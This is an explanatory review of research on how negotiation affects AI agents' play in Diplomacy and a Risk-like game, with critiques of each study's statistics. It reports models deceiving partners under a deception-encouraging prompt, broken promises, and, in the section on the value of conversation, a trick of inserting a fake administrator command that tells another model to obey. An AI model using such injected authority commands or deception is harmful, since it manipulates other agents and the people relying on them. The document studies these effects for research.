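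Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. Cicero negotiated in every game, so we can't tell from its score how much the messages helped. Diplodocus, which also plans with a form of piKL, scored 26 to 27 percent against people in no-press games, where players can't send messages. The opponents and conditions were different, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of messages, but good planning was evidently enough to reach a score like Cicero's in no-press games.

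Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that Cicero models conversation only in terms of the current turn's orders. It doesn't account for how a message might affect a relationship several game years later, which is a large part of why human players send messages.

### Strong tactics and weak persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people recruited from Diplomacy forums, and Cicero played the remaining countries. Unlike the players in 2022, these people knew they would face an AI.

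A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. If people won the other four games, a copy of Cicero won about 20 percent of the time and a person about 6 percent.

The team's comparison of planned and final orders gave these rates of persuasion and broken commitments:

| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages that broke a commitment |
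|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages, but people were twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and hasn't mastered communication. The claim about strategy seems right, since Cicero won far more often despite being less persuasive.

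The persuasion gap is harder to interpret because people could usually tell which players were Cicero. The average F-score of their guesses, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. They may have ignored good suggestions because a machine made them. In the 2022 league, no player wrote a message during the games indicating that they had spotted the AI, so the same suggestions might have worked better there.

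The listener also mattered at least as much as the speaker. Compared with conversations between two people, the speaker's success rate was 12.5 percentage points lower when a person talked to Cicero and 10.2 points lower when Cicero talked to a person.

The figures for broken commitments are less reliable because the program that detected them had a precision of 0.51. About half of the commitments it flagged as broken were false alarms.

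People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (5.3 percent), and 45 of their messages to people (2.0 percent). Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7 and 0.6 percent because they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. The team suggests that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold grudges.

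Players were also bad at judging honesty. They suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other people's, and they caught only five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

### Cicero among silent copies of itself

The same team ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. Three copies could send messages and four were silent. In 60 games, the three copies sent messages in ordinary English. In another 60, they sent only messages about game actions. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched by country and year.

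Messages limited to game actions, the best kind, gained players 0.2 more supply centers than random messages, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 centers. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that the choice of country mattered 14 times as much as the best communication. The exact ratio means little because the true benefit of communication could be zero, but the interval rules out a benefit close to 2.8 centers.

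If anything, this test should have favored real messages, because random ones could have misled the players who received them. However, it shows only how much Cicero gains by talking to other Ciceros, which rarely change their plans because of a message.

### Negotiation in SPIN-Bench

A general-purpose language model has no separate planning module, so it must both choose the orders and write the messages. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models in four-agent Diplomacy games, with and without negotiation. Those models are now several generations old.

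| Model | Centers, no messages | Centers, messages | Successful attacks, no messages | Successful attacks, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 69% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 14% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 23% | 20% |

Yao and colleagues focus on the losses of o1 and o1-preview, two of the strongest planners. They suggest that intense social interaction disrupts a model's reasoning and makes its planning less coherent.

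The order success rates don't fit this explanation well, because much worse planning would probably make more orders fail. With messages, o1's attacks succeeded almost twice as often, and the success rate of its ordinary moves rose from 70 to 85 percent. Instead, o1 may have been too peaceful. In a separate analysis of messages from six-agent games, it had by far the highest ratio of peaceful to hostile messages, about nine to one, and others accepted 67 percent of its proposals, the highest rate of any model. An agent that makes peace with all its neighbors will attempt fewer hopeless attacks but also capture fewer centers. Or the other players may have used their messages to unite against the leader.

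The change may also be due to luck. The center counts are all whole numbers, which suggests one game per setting. If so, a model that was lucky in the silent game would usually do worse in the next one, whatever the rules, and an unlucky model would usually do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished the silent game with no centers, so its count could only stay the same or rise.

### o3 and Kimi-K2

Duffy and colleagues used a more controlled setup, in which the model under test always played France and Devstral-Small played the other six countries. Each model played 20 games that ended in 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Fixing the seat and opponents removes two large sources of luck, but the results apply only to France playing against copies of Devstral-Small.

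The score of a game is

$$Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived, and $C$ is its number of centers at that point. $W$ is 1 if the model won and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores make sense if the years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with 12 centers then scores 25 + 12 = 37, one that wins in 1920 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48, and one that loses its last center in 1910 scores 10.

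The two best models were OpenAI's o3, averaging 41.2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, averaging 40.6. The other countries had a much better opinion of o3 than of Kimi-K2, even after adjusting for the size of its military. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether this was lowering o3's score, because a player may be reluctant to take territory from its friends, so they ran the same benchmark without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021) and 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79). The team takes this as a sign that o3 plays better when it has no negotiated obligations.

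A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were really equally good. The first gap is therefore unlikely to be luck, while the second easily could be. It is tempting to conclude that messages shrank o3's lead, but neither p-value tests that. The relevant number is the difference between the two gaps:

$$3.1 - 0.65 = 2.45$$

The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the first gap and 2.4 for the second. If the two sets of games were independent, the standard error of the difference is

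$$\sqrt{1.3^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 2.7$$

so the difference is smaller than its own standard error. Its p-value is about 0.4, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 8. The data are compatible with messages costing o3 its lead, with no effect, and even with messages helping it. The large p-value for the games with messages also doesn't show that the models were equal there. The interval for that gap runs from about −4 to 5, which easily includes 3.1. To have a good chance of detecting a real change of 2.45 points, the team would have needed about 200 games per model in each setting instead of 20.

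More games wouldn't completely settle the question, because o3's lead could also have grown if Kimi-K2 had done worse without messages. The hypothesis is about o3, so the best test is to compare o3's own scores with and without messages.

Some other results fit the idea that messages restrain Kimi-K2 less than most models. GPT-4o identified promises and checked whether players kept them. Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent of its promises, the most of the four models in this analysis, and nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks. But o3 wasn't one of the four, and a broken promise isn't always a betrayal. All four models broke between 66 and 76 percent of their promises to support another unit, and language models often get support orders wrong. The check counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so it can include cases where a player tried to help but got the order wrong.

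### Real, random and missing messages in Welfare Diplomacy

In Standard Diplomacy, seven copies of a model average one seventh of the total whether or not they can talk. In Welfare Diplomacy, all seven can gain, so comparing games with and without messages shows whether talking makes the group better off.

In the standard games that Mukobi and colleagues ran in 2023, the models could always talk, so the welfare scores don't measure the effect of messages. Mohammed and colleagues had copies of Gemma play each other with real messages, random messages or no messages, and ran each version five times. Each random message contained a greeting to the other player, the name of the turn and a random number.

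Real messages led to higher Nash welfare than random messages or silence. The random-message control rules out the possibility that receiving any message at all makes the agents more cooperative. It may be imperfect, though, because an agent that writes a real message has to think about its plans and its neighbors, which may improve its orders even if nobody reads the message.

In a sample game, Turkey and Austria used messages to divide the Balkans, agreeing that Turkey would take Bulgaria and Greece and Austria would take Serbia and Rumania. In the first Winter, they promised each other that they would stay at three units and keep the border frozen. Players without messages could still avoid each other's centers and disband units one at a time to show good faith, but they couldn't agree on how to divide the provinces before moving or know what a neighbor planned to do in Winter.

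The study was mainly about machine translation, so the team could also see what happens when messages are distorted. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey used English, while Germany, France and Austria used German, French or Arabic, and one of five models translated messages between the groups. In 46 cases the model translated "disarmament" as its opposite. Games with more of these errors had more conflicts (a correlation of 0.34) and more failed orders (0.32), but almost exactly the same welfare.

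These correlations come from 75 games, and Mohammed and colleagues stress that they don't prove causation. The errors may have come mostly from one language or one weak translator that could also have caused other problems. Still, bad translation appears to have reduced welfare much less than removing real messages did, possibly because much of the benefit comes from a simple shared intention to disarm. Players can convey that intention even in quite garbled messages, but not precise plans for particular units.

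### Silencing one player

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that Diplomacy is so complex that planning ability matters more than how agents deal with each other, so they built a simpler game, based on Risk, to test negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions. Players see only the territories they own or border. On each turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages and send up to two troops to help a rival. As in Diplomacy, agreements aren't binding.

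The team used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An agent that could negotiate normally won 36 of 162 games (22.2 percent). When the team stopped it from starting or receiving conversations, it won 20 (12.3 percent, p = 0.013).

The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues tests something different from the Diplomacy experiment, although it looks like much better evidence for the value of talking. O'Neill and colleagues silenced one player while the other three kept negotiating, so that player lost its own deals and also faced rivals who could still make deals against it. Duffy and colleagues turned off messages for everyone, so France lost its allies' promises, but its enemies could no longer conspire either. An agent could easily do badly as the only silent player and well when everybody is silent. A strong planner like o1 might even benefit from silence, since the other players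 would find it harder to unite against it.

### What the difference measures

Suppose agent $a$ plays with partners $P$, and $S$ is its average score. The value of conversation to that agent is then

$$\Delta(a, P) = S_{\text{messages}}(a, P) - S_{\text{silence}}(a, P)$$

$\Delta$ depends as much on $P$ as on how well $a$ negotiates. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, a prompt that encouraged deception raised the share of negotiations in which an agent deceived its partner from 21 to 83 percent, and raised the agent's win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 percent (p = 0.017). Its opponents were language models that rarely turned down a deal. The same lies might have backfired badly against experienced players who tell each other what they have been promised.

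Duffy and colleagues found an even cruder example when they tested persuasion on Mistral-Small. One method was to insert a fake command from an administrator telling the other player to obey. It worked about as often as the best ordinary method but improved relations more than twice as much. A model that used this trick in full games could have an excellent $\Delta$ even if it couldn't negotiate.

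$\Delta$ also depends on the agent's tactics, so two equally persuasive agents can have very different values of $\Delta$. Suppose Turkey persuades Austria to support an attack on Rumania but then orders its own army somewhere else by mistake. Turkey gains nothing, even though the persuasion worked. In Duffy and colleagues' games, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders, so problems like this were probably common. An agent that would have taken Rumania anyway also has less to gain from Austria's help.

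The measure is still useful for finding out whether a particular agent benefits from talking to a particular group. To compare negotiators, an evaluator would need to give them the same tactics, as the competitions that used D-Brane's module did, and test them with several kinds of partner.

### What tests without people miss

People make very different partners from language models. In a study by O'Neill and colleagues, 40 students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and models then played from the same starting positions. The people won 41.5 percent of their games, the average model won 22.0 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent.

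| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the first figure for people as 73.5 percent. With either figure, people walked away from negotiations much more often than models did, and they promised much less help. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did but negotiated in nearly the opposite way.

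The evidence that people are less reliable is weaker. The difference between people and the average model in agreements kept could easily be chance (p = 0.43), although the original abstract of *Cooperate to Compete* describes people as significantly less reliable than language-model agents. The later conference abstract limits the claim to the best human players and the best model, for which the evidence is stronger.

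These differences matter when researchers try to improve an agent. A prompt to negotiate more aggressively raised the average agent's win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent (p = 0.024). The prompted agents made more counteroffers, but 95 percent of their negotiations still ended in a deal because the other models nearly always gave in. People would probably have tolerated much less aggressive bargaining, since they already failed to reach a deal in about one negotiation in six. O'Neill and colleagues tested their prompts only against models, so prompts that help against models could be bad advice for playing against people.

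Li and colleagues compared how people and models write in Diplomacy itself by asking three fairly small models to take a player's place and reply to the last message in each of 1,000 negotiations from human games. Another model labeled the replies for the eight tactics that the team had linked to success among people. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in how much it discussed moves and shared information. All three matched people poorly in expressing personal thoughts and offering reassurance.

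The team then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from periods in which the sender gained supply centers, and the models' mix of tactics became more like that of humans. This doesn't necessarily make them better negotiators. Players also gain centers because they have strong positions or weak neighbors, so many of the training messages had little to do with the gains. Li and colleagues didn't test the trained models in full games. Even if these tactics work on people, they may not help an agent much when it negotiates with other models.
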